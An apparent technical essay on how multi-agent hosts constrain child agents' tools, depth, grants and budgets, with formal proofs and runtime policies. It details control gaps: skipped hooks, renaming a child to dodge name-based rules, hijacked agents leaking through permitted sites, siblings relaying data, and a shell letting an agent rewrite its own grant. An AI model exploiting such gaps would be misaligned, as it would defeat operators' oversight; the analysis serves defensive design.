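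Claude Code doesn't always enforce the limit of 20. Once the limit is reached, a call to start another child fails and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. But the host doesn't check the limit when the parent resumes a finished child, so the number running can go above 20. Claude Code also doesn't enforce the limit in sessions that use its "ultracode" setting, and agents started by its workflow feature have separate limits.

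Depth settings are hard to compare because vendors count differently. Claude Code's three levels are all below the main conversation. Pydantic AI's default is also three, but according to Pydantic's *Subagents*, that number includes the top-level agent, which leaves two levels below it. The following table counts only the levels below the first agent.

| System | Default depth | Limit on number | Limit on agents running at once |
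|---|---|---|---|
| x1agent | 1 | — | — |
| Pydantic AI | 2 | Optional cap on calls to each child | — |
| Claude Code | 3 | None in total | 20 per session, with exceptions |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent | 8 per parent |
| Wang and Sengupta's port | 5 | 10 per parent, 100 per session | — |
| OpenAI, Responses API | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree |

Some hosts check depth again after creating a child. If an OpenClaw operator lowers the limit, agents already running lose the tools for starting children.

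### What Claude Code enforces from a definition file

The header of a Claude Code definition file can contain more settings than the reader's file did, and several fields have side effects that a developer might not expect. Anthropic documents these among others:

| Field | What the host does | Side effect or exception |
|---|---|---|
| `tools` | Limits the child to the listed tools | Without this field, the child inherits every tool available to children |
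| `disallowedTools` | Removes tools | `Bash(git push *)` removes the whole shell, not just pushes |
| `model` | Sets the child's model | The parent can choose a different one in its request |
| `maxTurns` | Stops the child after a set number of turns | The parent can resume it |
| `permissionMode` | Sets which actions need a person's approval | The main conversation's mode often overrides it |
| `memory` | Gives the child a lasting folder for notes | Turns on the tools for reading, writing and editing files |
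| `hooks` | Runs the developer's own checks during the child's work | The host skips them until the user trusts the folder |
| `mcpServers` | Connects the child to outside tool servers | The child can get tools that its parent lacks |

The `memory` field could undo the reader's restriction to tools that don't change files. If a developer adds `memory: project` so that the reader can remember past faults, the host also turns on the writing and editing tools.

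The `permissionMode` field often has no effect. If the main conversation is in "auto" mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, the child also runs in auto mode, whatever its file specifies. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, so on those plans a stricter mode in the child's file has no effect unless the user has changed the session's setting.

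Hooks have a more serious gap. In the earlier example, a child may read a database but not change it, because a script inspects each command first. If that child's file is in a project folder that the user has not yet marked as trusted, Claude Code starts the child anyway, skips the script, and records an error only in a debug log. The session's general permission rules still apply, but the rule against writing to the database does not. Skipping the script is reasonable because a stranger's project could include a harmful one, but refusing to start the child would have been safer.

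The `mcpServers` field is a deliberate exception to narrowing. It connects the child to servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Anthropic recommends the field for keeping a server's tools out of the main conversation while the child uses them. The child's extra authority comes from whoever wrote the file, not from the parent. If the file is in a project folder, the user must trust the folder before Claude Code connects to a server the file defines, but files in the user's personal folder need no such approval.

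Even a correct list of tools can give children different tools, depending on whether they run in the background. Children run in the background by default, and Claude Code gives background children a smaller set of built-in tools. It removes the others without an error unless no tools are left. Recent versions name misspelled fields, such as the "disallowed_tools" line mentioned earlier, in the debug log and suggest the correct spelling, but the child still starts.

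### Refusing a request that the host can't enforce

By contrast, Hermes's plugin interface rejects requests that use unsupported settings. A plugin can request a child agent with certain toolsets, which are named groups of tools such as "file". The host rejects the request if a toolset is unknown or would give the child tools its parent doesn't have. The request format also has fields for blocking individual tools, changing the working folder and setting a time limit, but the host rejects any request that uses any of them. Nous Research plans to keep rejecting these requests until Hermes can support the fields without weakening isolation.

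If a plugin requests a reader with the "file" toolset but without the tool that writes files, Hermes returns an error. If Hermes ignored the restriction, as Claude Code ignores a field it doesn't recognise, the plugin would get a reader that can write files, with no sign of the problem. But the plugin cannot build the narrower reader this way, and has to use the whole toolset or find a smaller one.

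Pydantic AI does not compare a child's tools with its parent's. By default, the child inherits none of the parent's tools, and the developer attaches tools to each child in advance. This keeps unneeded tools away from the child, but the developer can still give it a tool that the parent lacks. The developer can also mark a child as read-only, and the host then refuses commands and file changes made through the framework's own file interface. A tool written in ordinary Python can bypass that interface, so Pydantic advises giving a read-only child only trusted, read-only tools.

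OpenClaw's operators can allow different tools for different people who message an agent. When a message leads the agent to start a child, the host copies the sender's limits to that child, so a guest who isn't allowed to use the shell can't get around the rule by having the agent start a child.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A host can keep a child from using a tool by leaving it off the list that the model sees or by refusing the call. At the depth limit, Claude Code removes the tool for starting agents from an ordinary child, which then has to do the work itself. A forked child, which begins with a copy of its parent's conversation, keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it. Anthropic notes that a fork's prompt and tools are identical to its parent's, which lets the service reuse work it has already done on that text. Removing the tool would prevent that reuse and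 raise the cost, which is probably why the fork keeps it.

Hiding a tool keeps the model from wasting steps on calls that will fail. However, a model can write a call to a tool that is not on its list, for instance because planted text names the tool. If the host would carry out that call, hiding the tool provides no real protection. A refusal by the host works even when the list is wrong, as with the outdated list of agents on x1agent.

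### OpenFang's two gates

OpenFang (2026) is an open-source host written in Rust. In March 2026, its developers described it as feature-complete but still likely to have rough edges. One gate checks each call, and another checks the creation of a child. OpenFang's *Capability-Based Security* calls a single permission a "capability", such as permission to use a certain tool or connect to a certain website. An agent's grant is its list of capabilities.

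LibreFang's *Security Model & Sandboxing* prints the code of both checks for a project that uses the same function names. In simplified Python, they look like this:

```
def call_allowed(grant, needed):
    return any(matches(held, needed) for held in grant)

def child_allowed(parent_grant, child_grant):
    return all(call_allowed(parent_grant, wanted)
               for wanted in child_grant)
```

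LibreFang's first function, `check_capability`, passes if any capability in the agent's grant covers the action. The second, `validate_capability_inheritance`, applies the same test to each capability the child would have, checking it against the parent's grant. If they all pass, the child's grant is a subset of its parent's.

**The gate at each call** applies to add-on code, such as a plugin that searches invoices. This code runs in a sandbox, where it can't open files or use the network directly. According to OpenFang's *Defense in Depth*, it can act on the outside world only through the function `host_call()`. Suppose the reader agent has been granted read access to files under `/billing/`. If its plugin tries to read `/billing/invoice.py`, the host finds a matching capability, checks that the path is safe and returns the contents. If the plugin tries to write to the same file, the host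 finds no match and returns an error without accessing the file. OpenFang documents a similar check for tools the model calls directly, and it also filters the list of tools given to the model.

**The gate at creation** runs when a parent asks for a child. The parent first needs the capability to start agents at all. The host then reads the child's definition and compares it with the parent's grant. It takes that grant from its own records, so the parent cannot exaggerate what it holds. OpenFang gives an example of each outcome:

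- The parent may use any tool whose name begins with `file_`. It asks for a child with `file_read` and `file_list`. Both names match, and the host creates the child.
- The parent has only `file_read` and no network access. It asks for a child with `file_read`, `web_fetch` and access to any website. The host refuses the whole request, although `file_read` alone would have passed.

The child agent keeps the same grant for as long as it runs. OpenFang plans to let operators add and withdraw capabilities while an agent is running, but in the documented version they have to stop the agent to withdraw one.

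Under the subset rule, a parent must hold every permission that any of its descendants will need. In the second example, the parent needs web access before it can create a reader that fetches pages, even if the parent never fetches one itself. The sample "orchestrator" in OpenFang's own documentation doesn't meet this requirement. It has no network access and, according to a comment, delegates network tasks to its children. The host would refuse to create those children.

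The sample orchestrator could still get the work done by messaging an existing agent that has network access, since its grant allows messages to any agent. The check at creation does not apply to messages. An operator who wants to keep an agent off the network has to restrict which agents it can message as well as which children it can create.

LibreFang's code, as printed in its documentation, has two further gaps. The first concerns numerical limits. A parent with a limit of 10,000 tokens may create a child with a limit of 5,000, but the function would also approve three children with 10,000 each, because it checks each child separately and never adds up their limits. Pydantic AI handles this better by counting all the agents' tokens together by default, so one limit covers the whole tree.

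The second gap is that LibreFang compares the requested path with the grant before following any link to the real file. If `/billing/` contains a link to a password file elsewhere, the requested path matches the reader's grant and the host opens the password file. OpenFang's path check closes this gap by comparing the file's real location with the permitted folder.

### One set of tools for every agent

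OpenAI's hosted mode omits most of these checks, since all its agents share one set of tools and the tree can grow to any depth or total size. The main limit is on how many children can work at once, and unlike OpenClaw's limit, it applies to the whole tree. OpenAI recommends the default of three for most work but sets no maximum.

There is a reasonable case for this design. OpenAI presents the mode as a way to get parallel work without programming the coordination. In one of its examples, three agents review a code change, looking for errors, security problems and missing tests. All three read the same text, so separate permissions would add little. A child also never gets stuck because its parent failed to predict which tool it would need, and there are no grants to misconfigure. The design trivially satisfies narrowing, because a child always has the same tools as its parent.

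The drawback is that delegation never reduces risk. The reader has the tester's tool for running commands while it reads bug reports from strangers. If a planted instruction reaches the reader, it can lead the reader to try to use anything in the tree. The limit of three also doesn't prevent a runaway job, because new children can keep starting as others finish. OpenAI suggests adding an instruction, such as not to create children unless the user asks, but this is only a prompt and isn't enforced.

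Developers can add some of the missing protection themselves. Each call to a developer-defined tool includes the name of the agent that made it, so the developer's program could refuse to run commands for the reader agent. OpenAI's sample programs instead run every call and use the names to sort the output.

The parent chooses these names, so a rule based on them can miss an agent. If the program blocks commands from `/root/reader`, the parent can create another reader named `/root/helper`, which the rule won't block. A rule that allows file edits only from `/root` is safer because that name is fixed. Neither rule covers tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search, because those calls never reach the developer's program.

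### What documentation can't settle

OpenFang's pages give conflicting descriptions of one of its main checks. *Defense in Depth* describes a function that checks only five named tools and allows all others. *Capability-Based Security* says that every tool needs a matching capability. If a developer added a tool for sending email, every agent could use it under the first description, but under the second the host would refuse it until someone granted the capability. Finding out which description is correct requires checking the running code. Most of OpenFang's 16 defences could not replace a missing permission check, because they do unrelated jobs such as limiting how often a client can send requests. OpenFang nonetheless assures readers that if one defence fails, 15 others remain.

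Documentation also doesn't show how operators configure these systems, only the default values. If an OpenFang operator grants the main agent every capability, the check at creation can't reject any of that agent's children, because their capabilities will always be a subset of its own. A Claude Code user can raise the depth limit with one line in a settings file.

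## Proofs that a child cannot hold more authority than its parent

OpenFang's gate for new agents applies a rule that computer scientists at MIT worked out in the 1960s for machines that ran programs for many people at once. In their design, every running program had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the program could do with it, for instance read it but not change it. A program could set up a subordinate program and give it only capabilities from its own list, with the same rights or fewer. It could also stop the subordinate and take capabilities back.

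Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains why a permission should be passed along with the request that uses it. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, users could run a shared compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing records.

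### What the proof needs

The basic proof of narrowing is short. Suppose the parent in the billing repair starts the tester, and the tester starts a helper. If the tester's permissions are a subset of the parent's, and the helper's are a subset of the tester's, then the helper's are also a subset of the parent's. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) repeats this step to prove that authority can never grow along a chain of any length.

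*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result for a whole network of delegations and states the conditions it requires. A delegation may only remove capabilities and add obligations or restrictions. A checkpoint must also verify each delegated grant and test actions against it. If an agent can bypass the checkpoint, it can exceed its grant even when every grant is correct. The hard part is therefore showing that a running host meets these conditions.

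### Grants and tokens in L3M

L3M, a host that Eisenach and colleagues built at Amazon, is an attempt to do that. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state theorems about a program and have a small piece of software, the kernel, check the proofs. The theorems are about the code that runs, and L3M won't build if a change breaks one of them. It would still build if a change weakened what a theorem states, so Eisenach and colleagues want someone other than the agent to control the theorems whenever an agent works on L3M itself.

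A grant in L3M is a record with an entry for each kind of permission. In simplified form, the parent's grant for the billing repair could be:

```
create children:  persist
shell:            yes
websites:         docs.example.com, bugs.example.com
repository:       branches under billing/
mail:             its ancestors and descendants
```

The entry for creating children has three levels. With "off", an agent can't create any. With "drive", it can create only children that end when the call that started them returns. With "persist", its children can keep running after that call returns.

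A person writes the grant of the first agent, the root. L3M keeps all grants in a shared Git repository, in a place agents can't write to. When a parent requests a child, it states the grant the child should have. The host looks up the parent's grant in its ledger and compares the two entry by entry. For example, the child's list of websites must be a subset of the parent's, and its level for creating children must be no higher than the parent's.

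Some permissions are harder to compare than lists. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of permission to read one customer's case, which is narrower than permission to read all support records. Software can't work that out from the words, so someone has to define how the two compare. If the definition is wrong, the proof still holds under that definition, but the child may in fact have more authority than its parent.

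L3M also defines the overlap of two grants, which contains only what both allow. Eisenach and colleagues prove that the overlap of a requested grant and the parent's grant never exceeds the parent's. If a request fits within the parent's grant, the overlap is just the request. L3M refuses all other requests, so a child either starts with exactly the grant its parent asked for or doesn't start.

The grant takes effect through tokens, which are L3M's version of capabilities. When an agent starts, the host creates a token for each permission in its grant. Every operation that touches files, programs, the network, Git or the model requires a token. The web token contains the list of permitted sites. The tool that fetches pages must supply this token with the address, and the host checks the address against the list before it sends anything. If an agent's grant includes no websites, it has no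 web token, and the host doesn't offer the fetching tool to the agent's model. Every agent gets a few basic tokens, including those for its own files and the clock.

The main theorems about authority, in words, are:

- A child's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's.
- The grant of every descendant lies within the root's, once certain additions for each ancestor are counted.
- No agent can issue a grant to itself.
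- The host creates a token only for a permission that the grant contains, and a narrower grant never produces a token that a wider one would not.

The second theorem adds each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions to the root's grant before comparing it with the child's. Without these additions, the theorem would be false. A child gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list, so the child's grant can contain something that the root's does not. Eisenach and colleagues proved this with a concrete counterexample.

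In L3M, a parent can also impose an obligation on a child by attaching a standing watch, such as one that wakes the child whenever the main branch changes. A theorem shows that the child's model cannot cancel or alter the watch. Nothing guarantees that the child does anything useful when it wakes.

### Lending a budget of model calls

Permissions can be copied, but a budget can't. Two children can both have permission to read the same website, but they can't both spend the same 100 model calls, a point that LibreFang's check misses. L3M treats a child's budget as a loan, which reduces what the parent has left. The theorem for one batch of loans is:

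sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's original limit

The host refuses any loan that is larger than what the parent has left. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent.

Suppose the parent in the billing repair has 100 model calls and permission to use two websites. It requests a reader with 30 calls and permission to use three websites, a tester with 50 calls, and a writer with 40 calls to draft a note to customers. The table leaves out the calls the parent uses to make these requests.

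| Request | What L3M does | Parent's remaining calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: three websites, 30 calls | Refuses, because the parent has only two of the websites | 100 |
| Reader again: the two permitted websites, 30 calls | Creates the reader | 70 |
| Tester: 50 calls | Creates the tester | 20 |
| Writer: 40 calls | Refuses, because the parent has only 20 calls left | 20 |

The order of the loans matters. If the parent made the other two loans before correcting the reader's request, it would have 50 calls left after the tester's loan and 10 after the writer's. The host would then refuse a corrected reader request that it would have accepted earlier. Requesting all three loans in one batch wouldn't help either, since they total 120 calls. The host checks the sums, but the parent's model still has to choose which child matters most.

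Simultaneous requests can also exceed the budget. If two requests for 40 calls arrive together, and the host checks both against a balance of 50 before deducting either, it will lend 80 calls. *AOS* therefore requires the host to update the budget atomically, so that no other request can come between the check and the deduction.

L3M's theorem covers a single batch of loans. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a whole run, with later loans and returns, would need a further proof. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) goes further for a different system, proving that an agent and all its descendants together never spend more than that agent's budget, even when the system retries a task or changes its plan. The proof mainly requires a parent's budget to cover its own spending plus the full budgets of its children.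 It starts with agents that have no children, which can't exceed their own budgets, and works up to the root.

Even that kind of rule can fail when agents run on several machines. Suppose the tester borrows 50 calls and then stops responding. The host assumes it has failed, returns the 50 calls to the parent and lends them to a replacement. But the first tester had only lost its network connection, and it uses its 50 calls too. The two testers have now used 100 calls, even though each loan was within the parent's balance when the host made it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this failure and shows that rules about the size of loans don't prevent it. In the design it proposes, a disconnected agent can draw only on an amount set aside for it alone.

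Proofs about budgets also differ in how directly they apply to the running program. *Token Budgets* (2026), which documents 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, includes a proof for its own budget software but describes the result as "integer bookkeeping". Most of its formal checks apply to the specification, and it is still unknown whether the compiled program behaves the same way. L3M's theorems apply more directly to the running program because the host is also written in Lean, but they still rely on Lean's compiler.

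### Tools that agents write for themselves

An agent that can write programs might be able to write one that does more than the agent's grant allows. L3M lets an agent add its own tools and uses tokens to keep those tools within the agent's existing grant.

Suppose the reader has to look for the rounding fault in two thousand old invoices. Reading each one itself would use far more than its 30 model calls. It can instead write a short Lean program that goes through the files and lists the suspicious totals, which takes no model calls while it runs. The next time the reader starts, the host makes three checks before it offers the program as a tool:

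1. **The contents.** The program must not use unsafe features or create tokens of its own. The host checks the program's basic form before Lean processes it, because processing Lean code can itself run code.
2. **The declared permissions.** The program has to list the kinds of operation it uses, such as reading files. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, Lean rejects it.
3. **The agent's tokens.** The host offers the tool only if the agent's tokens cover everything on that list.

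When the program runs, it gets only the agent's existing tokens. It cannot call the model or use a shell. It can create children if the agent can, but those requests go through the same gate as any others. So the reader could write a program that fetches a hundred pages from its two permitted websites, but not one that fetches any from a third.

This proof is weaker than the one for grants. Eisenach and colleagues prove that an accepted program directly names only permitted building blocks. They also argue, with supporting tests, that the three checks together confine a malicious program, but no theorem covers the whole loading process.

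### Retiring an agent and its descendants

Retiring an agent in L3M removes its working folder and deletes its grant, so nothing can run as that agent again. If the agent has children, the host retires the whole subtree, deepest agents first. This prevents what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "orphaned instances".

The host keeps the agent's log and its work in the repository, so people can still see what it did. A separate step, called collecting, later deletes the agent's mail and its copy of its role instructions. Neither step can undo a web request the agent has made or a change it has pushed to another server.

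### Filtering tools in Metis and signing credentials in InterSAGE

L3M compares two complete grants. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes a host with a simpler rule that covers only the list of tools:

child's tools = (parent's tools ∩ profile list ∩ call list) − denied tools

The symbol ∩ means "what the lists have in common". The profile list belongs to the type of child, and the call list comes with the particular request. Suppose the lists for a reader are:

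| List | Tools |
|---|---|
| Parent's tools | read, search, edit, shell, fetch |
| Profile list | read, search, fetch, browser |
| Call list | read, fetch, edit |
| Denied tools | fetch |

Only "read" and "fetch" are in all of the first three lists, and the profile denies "fetch", so the child can only read. The formula can never give a child a tool that its parent lacks, because it starts from the parent's tools and only removes tools. But a missing list places no restriction on the child, so if both the profile list and the call list are missing, the child gets all its parent's tools except the denied ones.

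The result, like any list of tools, doesn't control what a child does with a shell, so Metis has a separate permission gate for that. Each child gets a copy of the gate with the parent's rules, but the child still shares the parent's machine and may share its network access and budget.

Yu tested the boundary in one case. With the gate and the tool filter both on, Metis blocked a forbidden action and hid all five tools that the child could have used to escape its limits. With both off, Metis allowed the action and left all five tools visible. Yu didn't test the two protections separately, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

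L3M and Metis both rely on a host that can look up the parent's authority. Agents from different companies may have no such host in common. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose that each agent carry a signed credential instead. It contains the agent's identity, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. To create a child, the parent asks its kernel, which here means the protected software that holds its signing key. The kernel then works through these steps:

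1. It checks the parent's chain of credentials back to a central registry.
2. It checks that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's and that the chain isn't too long.
3. It creates a new key for the child.
4. The registry issues the child's credential, signed with the parent's key. The credential expires no later than the parent's, and the child stays within the same customer's account.

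Revoking a parent's credential also revokes those of all its descendants.

A signature proves who approved a credential, but someone still has to check that its permissions are narrower than the parent's. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a related design, the software that receives a credential repeats this check at every step of the chain. It also verifies the signatures and checks whether anyone has revoked a link, so it relies less on every earlier check having worked.

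InterSAGE's guarantees assume that the registry is honest, that attackers can't break into the kernel, and that the cryptography is sound. Given those assumptions, the argument for narrowing is convincing, since an agent would have to forge a signature to widen its own credential. But Zou and colleagues present their work as a positioning paper and leave detailed cryptographic proofs and performance measurements to later publications, so the guarantees rest on this argument rather than on machine-checked theorems like L3M's.

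### Trimming a request or refusing it

When a parent asks for too much, a host can refuse the request or cut it down to what the parent can give. In simplified Python, for websites and model calls:

```
# Refuse, as L3M does
if not request.sites <= parent.sites or request.calls > parent.calls_left:
    raise Refused

# Trim
sites = request.sites & parent.sites
calls = min(request.calls, parent.calls_left)
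```

Both versions satisfy narrowing, so the proofs give no reason to prefer either one, but the choice affects the work. In the billing repair, a host that trims would create all three children at the first attempt. The reader would get two websites and 30 calls, the tester 50 calls, and the writer the last 20. The writer might run out of calls halfway through its note, and the parent would have none left to read anyone's answer.

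Trimming avoids a failed request, which the parent would need a model call or two to correct. It works well when the child didn't need the missing permission. But if the third website contained the explanation of the fault, the reader might search the other two, find nothing and report that no explanation exists. Unless the host reports what it removed, the parent has no reason to doubt that answer.

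If an agent requests a child with more authority than its own, L3M refuses the request and never trims it to fit. *AGENTCAP* treats a request for wider authority as "malformed, not merely denied", like a request that makes no sense. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. The agent can create a child that formats the summary and sends it only to the user. If it asks for a child that can also send data to an outside web address, the host rejects the request before the child receives any work.

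Refusal seems the better default when a model makes the request. A request for a new outside destination could be a mistake, but it could also come from a planted instruction, and a refusal leaves a clear sign of it. *AOS* adds that if a child needs more authority than its parent has, the system should get a new grant from an independent authority, such as a person.

Trimming permissions makes more sense than refusing the request when two existing agents start to work together, because neither can be expected to know the other's limits. InterSAGE refuses to create a child with excessive permissions, but when two agents open a session, it limits them to the permissions they share. The agent that receives the request can narrow these further.

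### How far the proofs reach

Later grants can give a child more authority than its parent, because the theorem about creation applies only at the moment the child is created. After that, L3M compares a new grant with the authority of whoever issues it, who may be a grandparent. Suppose the tester has no web access and has started a helper. The root agent can later give the helper access to one of its own two websites, and the helper will then have a permission that the tester lacks. This isn't a breach, because the permission is still within the root's grant, but it means that nobody can rely on the tester's limits to contain its helpers. A person can give any agent any permission, and the theorem about descendants doesn't cover records that include such a grant.

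The theorems cover separate checks, and none covers a whole session. The theorem about tokens, for example, shows that the host creates no token without a matching permission. That protects a file only if no one can forge a token and the code that opens files enforces the token's limits. L3M's build process rejects code that tries to create a token in the wrong place, but Eisenach and colleagues haven't proved that forgery is impossible. They argue, but haven't proved, that the parts work together safely.

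L3M relies on components that have to be trusted, including Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and a few other programs, and the model provider's service. A fault in any of them could defeat a check without making a theorem false. A permission called "wild" also gives an agent a shell with no sandbox. An agent with this permission could change its own grant with one command, and only a review of that command could prevent this. Eisenach and colleagues exclude the wild shell from their argument and leave the permission off by default.

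**A hijacked agent can do anything its grant allows.** L3M's threat model assumes that prompt injection succeeds and the model follows the planted instructions. If a stranger's bug report hijacks the reader, the reader can't add a website to its grant or write itself a tool that reaches one outside it. But it can still waste its 30 calls, give a false report or leak a password through a permitted website. Eisenach and colleagues state that a person who gives one agent both private source code and access to any website has made a leak possible, and L3M won't reject that combination.

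A very narrow grant reduces this risk but can also prevent the agent from doing its job. On a coding benchmark, L3M solved fewer tasks without a shell than with one.

Agents can also get around a narrow grant by asking another agent for help, as OpenFang's sample orchestrator could. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes this as a confused deputy problem, and includes a variant in which the agent creates a child that has the missing permission. Narrowing prevents only the variant. L3M reduces the opportunities to ask for help by limiting which agents each agent can send mail to. By default, the reader can't send mail to the tester, its sibling, but it can send mail to their parent, which has a shell. If the hijacked reader reports that a certain command reproduces the fault, the parent may run it, much as Tymshare's compiler wrote to the file a user had named.

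Narrowing a child's authority doesn't control what its parent tells it either, as when the forked reader received a database password. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which concerns data shared between organisations, acknowledges the same gap in its own limits on child agents.

Eisenach and colleagues suggest a way to use narrowing against planted instructions. A small program fetches the bug report and gives it to a new child that has no project files and no network access. The program asks the child one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in the discount code, and treats any answer other than "yes" or "no" as "unclear". The parent sees only the resulting word. Planted instructions may still hijack the child, but the child has nothing worth misusing, and the word passed to the parent carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. The answer can still be wrong, and the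 method protects the parent only if the parent never opens the report.

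## Which rules can be settled at construction and which only during use

When a parent requests a child, the host already has the parent's identity and the child's proposed model, instructions, tools, grant, budget and place in the tree. It can't yet check what the child will read, what it will write in its tool calls, or what other agents will have done by then. In the billing repair, the host can confirm in advance that the reader has 30 model calls and no tool for editing files, but not that it will never copy a customer's address into a web request.

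The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off. A check made in advance can cover everything that might happen, but only if the developer has fixed the possible steps. A check at each call also works for plans the model makes up as it goes, but it can't cover actions the model hasn't proposed yet, so it may allow nine steps of a plan whose tenth is harmful.

### A policy with four inputs

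Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, sort rules by the information each one needs. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- **A** is the agent, including recorded facts such as its purpose, owner and tools.
- **P** is the path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far.
- **s*** is the step it proposes to take next, with the input to that step.
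- **Σ** is shared state, such as a record of which agents have read confidential data.

The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. The host combines the results of all its policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If one policy returns 0.3 and another 0.5, the combined score is 0.65. Depending on that score, the host allows the step, pauses it (for example, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task. The formula treats the policies as independent, and many low scores can add up to a block. Ten policies that each return 0.1 also give a combined score of about 0.65.

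The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kyvvu, the three researchers' company, is developing a product in which the numbers indicate how serious a concern is, because the company doesn't yet have the data to turn them into probabilities. This limitation doesn't affect most of the policies the researchers expect organisations to use, which give a plain yes or no.

They give eight examples:

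| Policy | What the host checks | Inputs | Before the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition matches the registered one | A | Yes |
| Documentation | The agent has a recorded purpose, risk class and owner | A | Yes |
| Time restriction | The agent is working within its permitted hours | A | Yes |
| Personal data | A step that checks for personal data came before any access to it | P, s* | No |
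| Approval | A person approved before a high-risk agent acts outside the organisation | A, P, s* | No |
| Data exfiltration | How sensitive the data read so far is, if the agent now sends something out | P, s*, Σ | No |
| Information barrier | The agent doesn't cross between two sets of data that must stay apart | A, P, s*, Σ | No |
| Execution bounds | How many steps the agent has taken | P | No |

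A list of permitted tools is a simple policy that depends only on the agent and the type of step. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes some steps less likely but doesn't evaluate any step.

The integrity check uses a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. When someone registers an agent, the host stores the hash of its definition. At the start of each task, the host calculates the hash again and does not run the agent if the two hashes differ. Anyone who changes the definition on purpose has to register the agent again.

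Two rows of the table need qualification. An agent that starts a minute before its permitted hours end passes the time check and could then keep running for hours, so the host also needs to check the time during the run. The host has to count steps during use to enforce execution bounds, but it can set the limit when it builds the agent.

### Preventing a forbidden sequence by withholding a tool

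Reading a database is usually harmless, and so is sending an email, but an email sent after reading confidential records may leak them. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that "no amount of prompting or access restriction can enforce" a rule that depends on earlier steps.

Some rules about the order of actions can be settled when an agent is built, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose the reader agent must not make web requests after it opens a customer's invoice. If the host gives it access to the invoices but not to the web, it can't break the rule, whatever order it works in, and the host doesn't have to keep track of what it has opened. The paper acknowledges that removing a tool removes every path that uses it.

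The drawback is that the host also prevents harmless work. The rule would allow a reader with both powers to look up how the payment provider rounds discounts and then open the invoices. Without web access, the reader has to guess, or the parent has to look up the answer and include it in the task.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) calls a gate sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never blocks or changes a run that follows the rule. Suppose the rule is that a reader agent may not make web requests after opening an invoice. Withholding web access is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks requests made before the agent opens an invoice. In this way, access limits can enforce a rule about earlier steps, but only by ruling out some permitted sequences as well. A gate at each call can be both sound and transparent, by recording that the agent has opened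 an invoice and refusing its web requests from then on.

Ray proves that a call-time gate can be both sound and transparent only for rules where every violation happens at a definite step, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. A gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" in this way, because if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks the runs in which the confirmation would have come. The proof also assumes that the gate has the facts it needs. But whether an email contains personal data is often a judgment, and the software making it will sometimes be wrong.

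### Checking every path through a fixed workflow

The host can sometimes check rules about the order of steps before anything runs. Many frameworks let a developer write a workflow as a graph of steps and the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts that graph from four such frameworks and checks every path through it.

For example, a rule might require a person's approval before an agent issues a refund. Their tool removes all the approval steps from the graph and looks for a route from the start to the refund. Any route it finds avoids approval, and the tool shows that route to the developer. A call-time gate would reveal the fault only when an agent took that route, because it monitors individual runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that a monitor decides only about the run it observes.

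Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found a missing review step that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow did not reveal. These results show what the tool can detect but don't measure how common such faults are. In one of the frameworks, the tool recognises an approval step by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would not recognise a step called "manager_review" as an approval step.

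This method depends on the graph staying the same. If the system adds an agent during a run, someone has to check the new graph. The billing repair has no graph to check, because the parent's model decides which children to create as it works.

### Two siblings with one power each

Suppose the parent gives the reader agent the invoices but no web access, and creates a "researcher" with web access but no project files. Both grants pass the narrowing check, and neither child alone can both read an invoice and contact a website. But if the two can exchange messages, the reader can send the researcher a customer's details, and the researcher can put them in a web request. This leaks private data even though neither child exceeds its grant.

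To prevent this at construction, the host could block direct messages between the siblings, as L3M does by default. But both children report to the parent, which may pass text from one to the other. It often should, because the researcher needs to know what to look up. A check at construction would therefore have to consider every route by which text could travel between the two children, including routes through other agents.

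Eisenach and colleagues calculate how much such a pair could leak if the messages between them were limited. Call the private files S, the messages from the private agent M, everything the researcher sends out E, and the public information Z. If the researcher can learn about the files only from the messages, and the messages together always take up exactly k bytes, then:

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

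The left side is how much the researcher's outgoing traffic reveals about the private files to someone who already has the public information. The researcher can't reveal more than it learned from the messages, however many requests it sends.

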